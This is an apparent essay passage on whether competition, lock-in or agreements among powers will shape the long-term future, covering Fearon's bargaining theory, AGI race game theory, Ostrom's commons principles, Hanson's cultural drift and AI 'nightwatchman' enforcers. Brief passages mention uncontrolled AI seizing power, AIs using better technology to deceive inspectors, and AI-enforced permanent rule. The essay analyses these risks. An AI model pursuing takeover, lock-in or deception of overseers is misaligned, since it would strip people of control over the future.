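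If agents could fix their successors' goals perfectly and easily, competitors would go on adopting better tools and tactics, but their final aims would stay the same. The values that existed when this became possible would shape everything afterwards. *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, argues that AGI would make this feasible, and that AGI-based institutions could competently pursue a detailed set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. Stored copies would guard against drift, as with MacAskill's constitution-enforcing AI. Assadi adds that digital systems can correct copying errors and need not age or die.

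Even when a lineage can preserve its values, doing so can still slow its growth. Suppose each redesign of its AI systems doubles a lineage's resources. A reckless lineage completes a redesign every 12 months, while a careful one takes 13 because it checks that the new systems share its aims. After 65 years, the reckless lineage has doubled its resources 65 times and the careful one 60 times, so the reckless lineage has 32 times the resources if they started equal. The reckless lineage may have lost its original aims by then, but the careful one must still compete with it.

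Competition can also work against lineages that accept any successor, since they may pass on none of the traits that helped them succeed, including their willingness to experiment. Competition might therefore favour a moderate level of stability, with less checking of successors when new territory or new designs offer large rewards and more when growth is slow. There are loose historical parallels. Some countries founded colonies that broke away and later became very powerful, while the governments that tried hardest to control their citizens' beliefs have not generally become the strongest.

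Checking would slow down agents with bad values as well. A machine devoted to paperclips must make sure that its successors still want paperclips, so competitors that skip such checks could outgrow it. Continued selection would then threaten both altruists and fanatics, and favour agents with looser aims, such as wanting their successors to flourish whatever those successors value.

Wei Dai questioned Christiano's 2013 argument, pointing out that people would have to build systems with stable values soon, before much more evolution took place and while they still had altruistic values to give them. Those systems would then have to compete with designs whose aims were less stable, and Dai suspected that they might be too inefficient to survive unless they ruled alone. Christiano agreed that values could change in important ways during the transition to machine intelligence, and put the chance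 of handling it well at between 50 and 90 per cent. He also argued that competitors unable to plan for the distant future would be weak in the long run, unless they first won some irreversible victory, such as killing everyone else.

Hanson doubts that deliberate design will replace selection at all. In *Will Design Escape Selection?*, he argues that the complex structures people build to overrule competition consistently decay. His examples are mainly human institutions, so they are weaker evidence about digital systems that can restore exact copies of themselves. But an exact copy can still apply an old goal badly in circumstances its makers didn't foresee.

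### Which values expand

Jim Buhler applies the same reasoning to whole civilisations in *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*. The thesis is that some values encourage expansion more than others, so we should expect those values to be more common among the civilisations that control the most space. Someone who wants to spread for its own sake will probably claim more stars than someone who feels guilty about polluting space.

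Buhler distinguishes selection within a civilisation from selection between civilisations. If a civilisation fixes its values early, its members stop competing over them, and only selection between civilisations remains. Otherwise, he expects selection within civilisations to matter far more than selection between them, because it involves many more competing agents and generations.

He calls the thesis trivially true but is unsure how strong the effect is. The main reason to think it weak is what he calls convergent preemptive colonisation, which closely resembles strategy stealing. Agents with very different aims may all claim space first to avoid falling behind, then pursue their other goals later. Shulman, for example, argues that agents who want to fill space with happy lives would expand nearly as readily as locusts.

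One reader thought selection between civilisations would be extremely weak, and selection within them fairly weak. The reader added that the people now trying to control AGI seemed only somewhat more acquisitive than average. Buhler replied that the race for space has not begun, so we should not expect to see much selection yet. He imagines two groups of settlers, one of which will expand only if it can do so safely. If they race, the cautious group tends to lose. If its members instead join the other group to make it safer, they slow the project down and may lose their positions or their principles.

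Another reader pointed out that values could matter less because nothing can travel faster than light. If cheap engines can get close to that speed, mildly expansionist civilisations will spread nearly as fast as fanatical ones. A third reader suggested that the result depends on how many routes lead to the most advanced technology. If there are many, civilisations can avoid the ones they find repugnant. But if every route requires, for example, creating computer programs that suffer, civilisations that refuse to do so will fall behind those that are willing.

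### Testing the assumption

The strictest form of the strategy-stealing assumption covers every possible rival, so one kind of agent with a lasting advantage would refute it. Carlsmith finds this form surprisingly strong and suspects that it fails in important ways. A weaker version, that good values can keep up with the rivals likely to arise, is more plausible and easier to test.

Long-lived investment funds could provide some evidence. If patient investors outcompete others, funds that reinvest nearly everything should own a growing share of the world's wealth, and their saving should push returns down towards the rate of economic growth. The altruist's version also assumes that these funds keep their founders' purposes. A charity that grew for three centuries and then spent its fortune as its founder wished would support that assumption. If such charities usually came to treat growth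 as their purpose, that would instead support Hanson's prediction and Carlsmith's worry about gradual steps towards locusts.

AI developers could measure more directly how much keeping values stable slows development, by comparing how long it takes to build a more capable system with and without checking that it keeps the intended aims. Developers who run these checks may stay competitive if the delay shrinks as methods improve. But if every major advance makes the checks harder, developers who skip them will keep gaining an advantage for as long as there are advances to make.

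## The case for agreements among many powers

Developers who stop to check their systems need not fall behind if their rivals agree to run the same checks. Each party would keep its own aims and territory, and give up only a practice that does the group more harm than good. Supporters hope such agreements can end wasteful rivalry without creating a ruler.

Assadi gives two examples of coordination without a single controlling power. Governments around the world limited the use of CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the networks that make up the internet follow shared rules for routing traffic even though nobody can force them to. Both were fairly easy cases, because manufacturers found substitutes for CFCs and a network that ignores the routing rules mostly cuts itself off. Agreement is much harder when one party might defeat the others outright.

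### Why rivals fight when a bargain would suit both

War destroys lives and resources, so both sides would be better off reaching the same settlement without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks what prevents rational leaders from doing this.

Suppose two countries, North and South, dispute land worth 100. North has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, which would cost North 10 and South 15. North can expect 50 from fighting (60 minus 10), and South can expect 25 (40 minus 15). Both would do better with any peaceful split that gives North between 50 and 75. More generally, if the land is worth 1, North wins with probability *p*, and war costs North *a* and South *b*, this bargaining range runs from *p* − *a* to *p* + *b*. Its width is the total cost of the war, so a range exists whenever fighting is costly, as long as the two countries can divide what they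 want and do not enjoy taking risks.

Fearon argues that the lack of any authority above states, which many scholars blame for war, explains why states are free to fight but not why they would choose a destructive fight over a less damaging deal. Rivals may therefore not need a ruler if they can remove whatever blocks the deal. The two main obstacles Fearon finds are private information and the inability to make binding promises.

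In the example, North might not know whether war would cost South 15 or only 5. South would let North have up to 75 in the first case but only 65 in the second, and would fight rather than give up more. North can safely demand 65, or it can demand 75 and risk a war from which it expects 50. If North thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that war would cost South 15, demanding 75 brings it 70 on average, so it accepts a one in five chance of war. South cannot prevent this by announcing that war would cost it little, because it would say the same if war would cost it 15.

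Promises fail when power is shifting. Suppose the land yields 100 a year for ten years, and a war now would decide who gets all of it. South can expect 385 from fighting now (40 per cent of 1,000, minus 15). But North is growing, and after a year it would have a 90 per cent chance of winning. South could then expect only 75 from a war over the remaining nine years, so North would never have to give it more than that. Even if North gave South all of the first year's yield, South would end up with only 175, so it attacks now. Both countries would prefer a deal that gave South 400 over the ten years, but North would have no reason to keep its word once it was stronger. Fearon concludes that such wars come from the inability to commit, and not simply from one country's rise.

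He is less convinced by the idea that some prizes, such as the throne of Spain, cannot be divided, because rivals can usually compensate the loser, take turns or draw lots. *The Causes of War*, an outline for a university lecture, also lists the costs of peace. Two countries that must stay heavily armed to deter each other might find a single war cheaper than paying for those weapons indefinitely.

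Fearon writes about war, but the same reasoning applies to any contest that uses up something both sides value, including a race for distant stars.

### Technologies that might remove the obstacles

Some military secrets are hard to reveal in part. The United States might struggle to prove that its nuclear weapons could survive a surprise attack without helping an enemy find them. Assadi suggests that zero-knowledge proofs might help, since these cryptographic methods prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Reliable lie detectors, which do not yet exist, could let leaders show how much they would endure before giving in. If South could prove that war would cost it only 5, North would demand 65 and there would be no war.

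Escrow is one possible answer to broken promises. Jon Hovi and colleagues have proposed that countries signing an environmental treaty deposit large sums in advance, which they would lose if they broke the treaty. In the ten-year example, North would gain 225 by breaking its promise after the first year, because it could leave South 75 instead of the remaining 300. A deposit of more than 225 would remove this incentive. But North must be unable to seize the money or intimidate whoever holds it. Cryptographic escrow services might eventually make this possible without a trusted government, although their main users today are criminals.

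Rivals might also build machines together to enforce their agreements, an idea from Bostrom and Shulman that Assadi calls "treaty bots". Each side would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the design. A 2015 programming contest showed how difficult this could be. Contestants had to write nuclear warhead inspection software that would look legitimate to expert judges but secretly help one side cheat. The winning program changed how much data the inspection analysed, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. A country could use such a program to get credit for dismantling fakes while keeping its real weapons. Stricter programming languages might have prevented this trick, but the two sides could still misunderstand what their shared program would do.

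Some writers expect advanced AIs to avoid these problems by showing one another their code and modifying themselves to keep their promises. Assadi is not convinced, because if these systems resemble today's neural networks, they may understand their own workings no better than people understand their own brains. They might redesign themselves to be easier to inspect, since other agents would then prefer to deal with them, but better technology could also help them deceive. These doubts apply to every proposal that relies on inspection.

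Assadi cites an argument by Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, that growing wealth could also reduce conflict, because people value each additional dollar less as they become richer. Someone who already has plenty may prefer a guaranteed half of a prize to an even chance of winning all of it or nothing, which would make bargains easier to reach. Assadi points out that this is a fact about present human psychology and could change. An agent that valued its millionth galaxy as much as its first would be no more willing to compromise after becoming rich.

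Disputes about how the world should be run might also become less common. Some rest on factual questions that better social science could answer, and people might come to agree on moral questions after enough thought. Assadi considers both possible but doesn't predict either.

### Bargaining by software agents

Many good bargains never happen because finding the other parties, negotiating with them and enforcing the result take too much effort. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining took little money or effort, people could settle problems such as pollution by private deals. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, suggests that AI could bring the world much closer to this condition. Krier imagines that everyone has a software agent that knows their preferences and negotiates for them.

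In one example, a child with asthma lives on a street that delivery trucks use. The family's AI agent and the neighbours' agents ask for a fee from any truck that pollutes the air. The truck's agent compares the fee with the cost of another route and chooses the cheaper option. The agents waive the fee for a woman in labour who needs to reach hospital. The agents of 10,000 people living near a factory could similarly form a coalition almost instantly and name a joint price for accepting more pollution. *The Coasean Singularity?* also expects AI agents to make transactions much cheaper, but notes that the results will depend on whether the agents can operate across different companies' platforms.

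Krier's proposal also challenges the case for a central authority. A planner cannot know how much each person values quiet, clean air or a shorter journey, because people reveal much of this only through their choices. Even a benevolent planner might therefore impose crude rules that ignore things people care about. Agents that bargained continually could protect more of those things, at least for people with something to bargain with. For questions that wealth should not decide, such as the character of a neighbourhood, Krier would give everyone an equal vote.

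Even when negotiating is easy, people are tempted to hold out for more. Suppose a developer would pay up to 1.2 million for land that belongs to ten families, each of whom would sell for 100,000. If each family asks for 150,000, the deal fails. Krier suggests that the families privately report the lowest price they would accept, and that software combine the reports into one final offer with a common price for all. But a family whose report sets the common price could raise it from 100,000 to 115,000, and the developer would still buy, so Krier is too optimistic when he argues that exaggerating would only risk losing the sale. He also suggests taxing people on the value they claim for their property, which would make exaggeration expensive.

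A tax requires someone who can collect it. Krier's agents bargain within a society that already protects property and enforces contracts, but rival powers may have no such protection. Krier acknowledges a version of this problem, which he credits to the economist Daron Acemoglu: people with political power cannot credibly promise not to abuse it, however easily they can negotiate. Software agents might therefore help powers find a good bargain long before anything can make them keep it.

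### A race between two countries

Several researchers have applied game theory to a race between the United States and China to build AGI. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, begins with a single round of the game. Economic growth would be highest if both countries cooperated, but Root finds that they sabotage each other instead. The table shows illustrative payoffs for a game of this kind, with the American payoff first.

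| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **US cooperates** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **US sabotages** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

As with Anna and Ben's fishing boats, both countries choose sabotage and get 2 when they could have had 4.

Root then considers repeated rounds, pre-emptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might provide, and finds that each makes the situation less stable. For example, a decisive weapon might raise the payoff for sabotaging a cooperative rival from 5 to 10 and lower the victim's payoff from 1 to −5. A country would then gain 6 by sabotaging a rival that cooperated, and lose 7 by cooperating with a rival that sabotaged it.

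Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds dangers that both countries share, such as misuse of AGI or loss of control over it. Suppose that sabotage by either country leads to a reckless race that lowers each country's payoff by 2. A country that sabotages a cooperative rival would then get 3 instead of the 5 in the original table, which is less than the 4 it gets by cooperating. If both sabotage, each gets 0, and a country that stopped alone would get −1. Mutual cooperation and mutual sabotage are therefore both stable. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part.

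*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the AGI race has the structure of a stag hunt, because racing would put even the winner in serious danger. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, also argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. In a stag hunt, though, restraint is rational for a country only if it has good reason to expect the other to show restraint too.

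Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, work out how large the shared danger has to be. In their model, the country that builds AGI first gets *A* and the other gets *B*. A careful country has a chance *x*, below one half, of beating a rival that accelerates, and if either accelerates, both lose *c*. Each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, when

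(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

If *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 0.3, the left side is 12. A shared loss below 12 leaves the countries in a prisoner's dilemma. A larger loss makes mutual care stable, though mutual acceleration remains stable too.

Repeated meetings usually encourage cooperation, but a race to AGI ends when somebody wins it. Abraham and colleagues therefore also model a race in which AGI might arrive in any round. In their model, restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI approaches. Suppose the shared loss is 5 and each country keeps to one strategy throughout. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, both countries will stay careful as long as this earns them at least 0.8 more per round until it arrives than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50 per cent, staying careful must earn them at least 7 more per round.

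Each country must also be able to see what the other is doing. In RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, Sytsma and Moon (2026) argue that a government cannot prove its compliance to a rival unless it can monitor its own AI industry. They recommend licences, audits and registers of computing hardware. The time left to punish cheating shrinks as AGI nears, so they also recommend agreeing in advance that a country's treatment after AGI will depend on its conduct before it.

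Shared danger may not be enough to stop a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which countries race even though they expect to end up worse off. If building AGI first would be worth −5 to each country and coming second would be worth −10, each would rather come first. Voluntary pauses are unlikely to work in this region because they don't change the payoffs.

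Sabotage may also be less feasible than Root's game implies. In the essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr of RAND doubts that the US and China can credibly threaten to disable each other's AI projects without using nuclear weapons. The models identify what matters for cooperation, but nobody has measured the real payoffs. Two governments that estimate them differently could believe they are playing different games.

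### Evidence from villages

Research on shared resources offers evidence about real agreements that lasted. Assadi cites farmers in Switzerland and Japan who have avoided overusing common land for centuries without relying on the state. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom compared such successes with failures and proposed eight design principles for lasting institutions:

- Everyone knows the limits of the resource and who may use it.
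- The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more contribute more.
- Most people whom the rules affect can help to change them.
- The users, or monitors who answer to them, watch for cheating.
- Penalties start small and increase for repeated or serious offences.
- Users have quick and cheap ways to settle disputes.
- Outside authorities respect the users' right to organise.
- In large systems, local groups work within larger ones.

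Later reviews generally support the principles. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) examined 91 studies that tested the principles and found good evidence for them, though they recommended dividing some into more precise parts. Baggio and colleagues (2016) compared 69 cases of irrigation, fishing and forestry, and found that the most important principles varied with the resource. Clear limits on who may take part mattered most when the resource moved, as fish do, and monitoring mattered more when it stayed in place. A good fit between the rules and local conditions was important in all three kinds of case.

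We can't infer from these reviews how often a new agreement will succeed. Researchers chose communities they could study, not a random sample of attempts, and a community that is already doing well may find it easier to monitor its members and settle disputes. Ostrom herself classed the Alanya fishery as fragile despite its ingenious rotation of fishing spots.

Rival powers also differ from the fishers of Alanya, who could easily see a boat in the wrong place. A fisher who cheated gained some extra fish, but not the ability to drive everyone else from the sea. Small penalties can work when cheating is minor and repeated, but they come too late if the first offence gives someone a decisive weapon. The fishers also lived under a Turkish government that would have intervened if one crew had started killing the others. Two of Ostrom's principles concern authorities or organisations above the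 local group, and the most powerful states or civilisations may have none.

Great powers have one advantage over villagers, since ten governments can negotiate with and watch one another more easily than thousands of separate users can. The village evidence therefore makes it reasonable to expect durable agreements on practices that rivals can observe, provided they can survive a violation. It gives much less reason to expect an agreement on weapons that could decide the whole competition at once.

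### How agreements can go wrong

Stronger commitments could make conflict more likely if parties rushed to make them. In the dispute over land worth 100, North could bind itself to fight unless it received at least 74, and South could bind itself to fight unless North settled for 51. Whichever committed first would get most of the benefit of peace. If each committed before hearing of the other's commitment, they would have to fight, even though either would have accepted the other's terms. Agents that could bind themselves in a fraction of a second might do so before properly considering what their rivals would do.

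Tools that make promises more believable can also make threats more believable. A machine that reliably enforces a treaty could also reliably destroy a city unless someone pays a ransom. A policy of refusing all ransoms might discourage such threats, but only if the people who might make them knew about the policy in advance and believed it.

Some parties prefer conflict to a bargain. Fearon leaves aside leaders who benefit from a war while soldiers and citizens suffer, although he considers them very important in practice. He also makes an exception for states that enjoy fighting for its own sake. Locusts would be a similar exception, since they lose nothing from the waste that a bargain would avoid.

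A bargain can also benefit everyone who signs it while badly harming others. In 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria reduced the risk of a war among themselves by each taking part of Poland. Fearon's bargaining range has the same bias against the weak, because it depends on what each side could get by fighting. Animals, future generations and powerless minds would therefore depend on a powerful party that cared enough to bargain for them.

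Agreements divide the future roughly according to each party's strength, so they protect kindness or leisure only to the extent that the parties who want these things had power when they signed.

### Three conditions and a lower bound

Strong agreements are one of Assadi's three conditions for preventing an evolutionary future. The others are a world government and a strong defensive advantage, which depends partly on the physics of space.

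Assadi combines these into a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future. The bound is the chance that no world government arises, multiplied by the chance that strong coordination then fails, multiplied by the chance that defence is too weak after both have failed. Assadi does not defend particular estimates. The table shows the bound assuming all three failures have the same probability.

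| Chance that each condition fails, given that the earlier ones fail | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 73 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 22 per cent |
| 40 per cent | 6 per cent |
| 21.5 per cent | 1 per cent |

To lower the bound to 1 per cent, someone would have to be roughly 78 per cent confident that each condition would hold if the earlier ones failed. Assadi argues from this that nobody should dismiss an evolutionary future without some very confident beliefs about what lies ahead.

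The calculation leaves out the possibility that humans go extinct or uncontrolled AI seizes power. If there is a 10 per cent chance that one of these happens first, the bound falls from 22 per cent to about 19 per cent.

The bound also assumes that an evolutionary future is inevitable if all three conditions fail. Assadi finds it difficult to see how people could avoid one in that case, but does not prove that they could not. Competition might happen to lead somewhere that people would have chosen anyway, as Millidge partly hopes. Weak agreements and moderately strong defences might also be enough together, even if neither would be alone. Someone who thought there was an even chance of avoiding an evolutionary future in such ways would have to halve the bound, from 22 per cent to 11.

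The true probability could be well above the bound, because a world government might allow or even encourage harmful competition. The estimate also rises because each condition must last. Assadi notes that a world government could break up after a million years, having governed for only a tiny part of the time left for life on Earth. A treaty that collapsed after a thousand years would likewise have postponed the competition without settling how it ends.

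## The case for keeping competition alive

A world government or treaty that never broke down would permanently end large-scale competition, which Hanson regards as a danger in itself. Rivalry between cultures, firms and states gets rid of practices that do not work. Without it, mistakes could build up for centuries, and there would be no better-run neighbour to outcompete a bad government.

### Cultures that no longer die

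People copy one another's behaviour, and selection acts on what they copy. *Our Big Oops* (Hanson, 2025) compares this cultural evolution to driving on a winding road. A driver who goes too fast or steers too slowly for the bends will leave the road, and a culture that changes faster than selection can correct it will stop being adaptive, or able to survive and spread. Hanson thinks conditions have become much worse over the last three hundred years.

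| | Three hundred years ago | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures | One elite culture dominates the world |
| Selection | War, famine and disease often destroyed cultures | Cultures hardly ever die, and differences in birth rates are the main pressure left |
| Change in surroundings | Population doubled about every thousand years | The world economy doubles in under twenty |
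| Change from within | Peasants resisted it | People admire activists who change norms |

Suppose each of 100 separate cultures has a 1 per cent chance per century of adopting a ruinous norm. About one collapses each century, and its neighbours take over the land. A single world culture with the same 1 per cent chance will probably collapse within 7,000 years, and there will be no neighbours to take over its land.

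Hanson exempts technology and business, which improve at record rates because one firm can try something new without anyone else's consent. He worries about norms that people enforce on each other, such as those that affect family size. Falling birth rates are his main evidence. He is less sure about other possible symptoms, including mental illness, overcomplicated laws and excessive spending on medicine. These trends fit his theory, but they could have other causes.

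If current trends continue, Hanson expects the world's population and economy to peak and shrink, and innovation to stop. He expects insular religious groups such as the Amish, who double in number every twenty years, to take over. A group of one million growing at that rate would pass eight billion in 260 years. Once rich and peaceful, its members might form another world culture and drift too. Hanson wrote on his blog, *Overcoming Bias*, in October 2026 that civilisations may keep falling and rising indefinitely unless people find ways to adapt besides mass death and fragmentation.

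*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a response to his 2024 talk, objects that if the Amish replaced liberal societies, selection would be working as it should, and the loss would look bad only to people who valued the old culture. Hanson replied that this was his point, since Romans who loved their culture should have wanted to stop a Christian one from replacing it. He said he describes cultures from the outside so that people will notice the threat to their own. Another reader doubted that the Amish would replace liberal societies, because growing Amish communities might split and their liberal branches might become the new majority.

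Hanson replies that people have a reason to want their culture to be adaptive, because a culture that dies out can achieve nothing else. But this does not show that adaptive cultures are good. He suspects that rich societies are returning to the ways of foragers, with more leisure, travel and democracy, and less war, dominance, work and religion. Many people would welcome most of these changes. In Assadi's terms, these societies may be recovering what they lost to competition when farming spread.

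The remedies would also have drawbacks. Dividing the world into many insular groups would slow innovation, and Hanson grants that reviving poverty, war and disease would do severe harm. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, he says he knows of no more promising solution than futarchy, his proposal that voters choose goals and betting markets predict which policies will achieve them. But he expects such competent governance to make organisations larger, and perhaps to produce a world government, so futarchy could help create the single power he warns about.

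### Institutions that nobody can replace

In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson asks whether a world government would be more like an industry with many firms, which keeps innovating, or like a single firm, which grows more slowly as it ages. Large computer programs show how decay can happen. New features tie together parts that used to be separate, so each later change takes more work. Programmers can tidy the structure for a while, but they almost always eventually discard the program and write a new one.

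The subjects of a world government could not switch to another government the way customers can switch to another program. Its officials could spend their time on internal struggles and silence their critics without falling behind a rival. Hanson sees a mild form of this already in medicine, finance, aviation and nuclear power, where national regulators are reluctant to depart from a worldwide consensus.

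Hanson's evidence for rot comes mostly from systems that had rivals. He cites a 2023 study by Marten Scheffer and colleagues on how premodern states decayed with age, and those states had neighbours who may have helped bring them down. Older firms grow more slowly, but the research he cites does not show that they die at a higher rate. Hanson leaves the question open and wonders whether a simple government made of separable parts would last longer.

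### The temptation to forbid expansion

A world government might also decide to keep everyone in the solar system. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson notes that governments have long been growing in size and reach, and supposes that within a few centuries a world government will be managing economic competition, population growth and changes in values. Artificial life, which can evolve much faster than people, would make it more urgent to manage all three. Independent colonies around other stars could undo this work by growing without limit, adopting new values or outcompeting industries at home.

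The government could try to rule the colonies, but messages would take years to arrive, and a single colony that broke free for good could undo its success in controlling the rest. Suppose each colony has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking free. The chance that none does is 99 per cent with ten colonies, 37 per cent with 1,000, and about 1 in 22,000 with 10,000. Hanson therefore expects the authorities to be strongly tempted to ban settlement beyond some manageable distance. The same fears lead Bostrom to suggest delaying settlement until colonists can be expected to obey.

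Such a ban would put a civilisation at a great disadvantage if it ever met one that had kept expanding. Hanson estimates that such a meeting is roughly a billion years away, and doubts that it would matter much compared with immediate worries. Carlsmith suspects that life is so rare that we will never meet anyone. In that case, the main loss from a ban would be the lives and discoveries that settlers would have made possible.

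Hanson's prediction already has some support. Forethought argues that colonists should not be free to set off and govern themselves entirely, and hopes people will realise this before the first probes leave. But it would still allow most expansion, subject to regulation.

### How rule could become permanent

Internal decay might eventually bring down a bad world government, and death has so far limited how long any dictator could rule. An essay on the economics site Econlib (2005) argues that succession is the weak point of totalitarian rule. A regime needs successors who believe in it, but while freer countries exist, it must either expose those successors to outside influences or fall dangerously behind its rivals. The essay concludes that the great dangers are, in technology, anything that solves the succession problem and, in politics, movement towards world government.

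Advanced AI might make it possible to lock in a regime or a belief. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill imagines that Stalin could have copied his mind in the 1950s and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. Without outside interference, that regime could have lasted indefinitely. Rulers could also design new citizens to support them, and would then hardly need surveillance. A zealot might edit his own mind so that no future evidence could change a belief.

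MacAskill uses "persistent path-dependence" for effects that could easily not have happened, that last for much of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change how good the future is. Constant past upheaval does not rule out such effects, because history could still settle, as a roulette ball does after bouncing unpredictably. Much of that upheaval came from new inventions, natural disasters, rulers' deaths, and foreign rivals. Technology could remove the first three sources, and a world government would remove the fourth.

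A regime would not need all these tools at the start. Leaders who were secure for ten years could use the time to make themselves secure for another twenty, then forty, and so on. MacAskill calls this lock-in escape velocity. Whether it works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. With a one-in-ten risk at every stage, a regime would have a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten stages, or 10,230 years, and would almost certainly fall in the end. If the risk started at one in ten and halved at each stage, the regime would have an 81 per cent chance of lasting forever.

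Even well-meaning leaders might want to make their rule permanent. MacAskill notes that leaving the future open could seem reckless to anyone who feared that fascists might take over, and that fascists would have the same fear about liberals. He also thinks that people who seek absolute power are unusually likely to be sadistic or psychopathic, and that a dictator would never have to hear an opposing argument. *Singleton*, a forum post on world government, accepts that such a government would reduce the danger from nuclear war and pandemics, but counts a stable tyranny with mass surveillance as an existential risk too.

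MacAskill guesses that the variance of the future's likely value will shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. He assumes that AGI is likely to arrive and bring very rapid technological progress. Competition between rival powers might not prevent this narrowing, because even if none could conquer another, each could entrench its own rule at home.

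### The dangers of prevention

Carlsmith agrees that control on this scale is frightening, but thinks the best futures need a good deal of it. Nobody can bargain with locusts, so a society that fears them must stop anyone from creating them or keep them from growing strong. This could mean limits on reproduction, technology, military power and the settlement of space. He compares such control to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

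The controllers would need to foresee which agents will become dangerous. Agents might turn into locusts gradually, so there may be no obvious point to intervene. Selection also happens within companies, movements and governments as well as between them, and Carlsmith is unsure what it would mean to shut all of it down. The controllers would also have to handle rebellions and surprises, and keep their own values from drifting, without ending learning and exploration.

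People who favour control may get a worse version of it than the one they usually picture. Carlsmith's list of alternatives includes totalitarianism, incompetence and a stagnant monopoly that crushes newcomers. Suppose the best controlled future is worth 100, unrestrained competition is worth 30, and tyranny is worth nothing. Control is then the better choice if it has more than a 30 per cent chance of turning out well. If tyranny causes enough suffering to be worth −50, that chance must be above 53 per cent. Nobody knows the real values, so people who agree about the dangers can still reasonably disagree about whether to accept control.

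### A singleton with few powers

A singleton, as Bostrom describes it, could leave daily life mostly alone. A member of Carlsmith's audience suggested that it could allow every kind of value except the locusts'. Carlsmith replied that this would help if locusts were the only serious problem, but that each of the other ways good values might lose would need checking too.

Forethought's proposal for space is one of the most detailed attempts to keep such a power small. Each probe would carry a superintelligent enforcer called a "nightwatchman", after the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that only protects people and property and enforces contracts. It would stop colonists from seizing others' property, causing suffering on an astronomical scale, or doing anything that might destroy the universe, such as triggering a collapse of empty space that spreads at the speed of light. It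 would also block any new probe without a copy of it. Colonists would otherwise govern themselves.

Probes might have to wait while people reflected on the rules and learned more about the dangers. Later votes could change the rules. Once settlers had reached every available star and the expansion of the universe had carried the galaxies out of contact, the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off. Most lives might come after that, so only a small fraction of people would ever live under surveillance. But the inhabitants of a galaxy could then create as much suffering as they liked, and no one outside could intervene.

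Forethought acknowledges that the system could make a bad set of rules permanent. The rules might be so broad that they prevent moral progress, or so narrow that they leave loopholes. A single bug could also affect every colony. Using many designs would reduce that danger but raise the chance that at least one design has a fatal flaw. If that chance were 1 per cent for each design, it would be 63 per cent across 100 designs.

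Variety protected Hanson's peasants because a village that failed did little harm to the next one, but it protects much less if one failure can destroy everyone. The case for even a minimal singleton therefore depends heavily on whether such dangers exist, and physicists do not know whether a colony could destroy the universe.

Small powers may also grow. Hanson observes that governments tend to receive larger budgets and more authority when they fail at a task, as with the war on drugs. MacAskill warns that a worldwide commitment to a few minimal norms could lead to much more extensive lock-in. Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal if engineers could not guarantee that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow rules, and it would not trust any present government with this power.

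A working system would restore some of the variety whose loss Hanson regrets, since isolated colonies could develop very different cultures. It would do less for selection, because the nightwatchman would protect even colonies with failing institutions from conquest. Better practices could spread only if other colonies copied them or if the colonies that had them settled empty places first.

### Telling healthy selection from erosion

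The winner survives whether competition is correcting mistakes or destroying what people value, so we cannot tell which is happening from survival alone. Better evidence would come from the people who gave something up.

| What to observe | Healthy selection | Erosion |
|---|---|---|
| Why people abandon a practice | They have tried an alternative and prefer it | They still value the practice but cannot afford to keep it |
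| Where people go when they can move freely | Towards the winning culture | Away from it, even as it grows |
| What they do when the pressure eases | They keep the new practice | They return to the old one |

The last row may count against Hanson. If rich and peaceful societies are drifting back towards foragers' habits, then farmers' habits of hard work and obedience probably lasted because people needed them to survive. Hanson could answer that people who return to foragers' habits enjoy short-term comforts at their descendants' expense. To test this, researchers would have to find out whether people regret the change later in life, for instance by asking those with few children whether they had wanted more.

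Researchers could test the claim about drift by comparing policy areas. If Hanson is right, areas where countries experiment separately should improve faster than areas where regulators everywhere follow the same consensus, even after allowing for how hard each area's problems are. Insular religious groups offer a slower test. Hanson's forecast requires these groups to maintain high birth rates and retain most of their children as the groups grow. If many of the children leave, or the groups become more liberal as they get richer, the dominant culture can renew itself without collapsing first.

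## Whether cooperation at one level moves the competition to another

The Amish depend on close cooperation among their members, and Hanson expects insular groups like theirs to displace most other cultures. If that happened, cooperation within these communities would have helped them win a competition between communities. Competition can also move in the opposite direction, since a group's members may start competing with one another once the group has no rivals left.

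Biologists study both movements as multilevel selection, which is selection that acts on several levels at once, such as individuals and the groups they live in.

### Gains between groups, losses within them

In a simple example, two groups have ten members each, with eight cooperators in one and two in the other. Each member leaves one offspring plus five times the share of cooperators in its group, but helping reduces a cooperator's total by one. In the first group, a cooperator leaves 4 offspring and a defector leaves 5. In the second, a cooperator leaves 1 and a defector leaves 2. Offspring behave as their parents did.

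| | First group | Second group | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 8 of 10 (80 per cent) | 2 of 10 (20 per cent) | 10 of 20 (50 per cent) |
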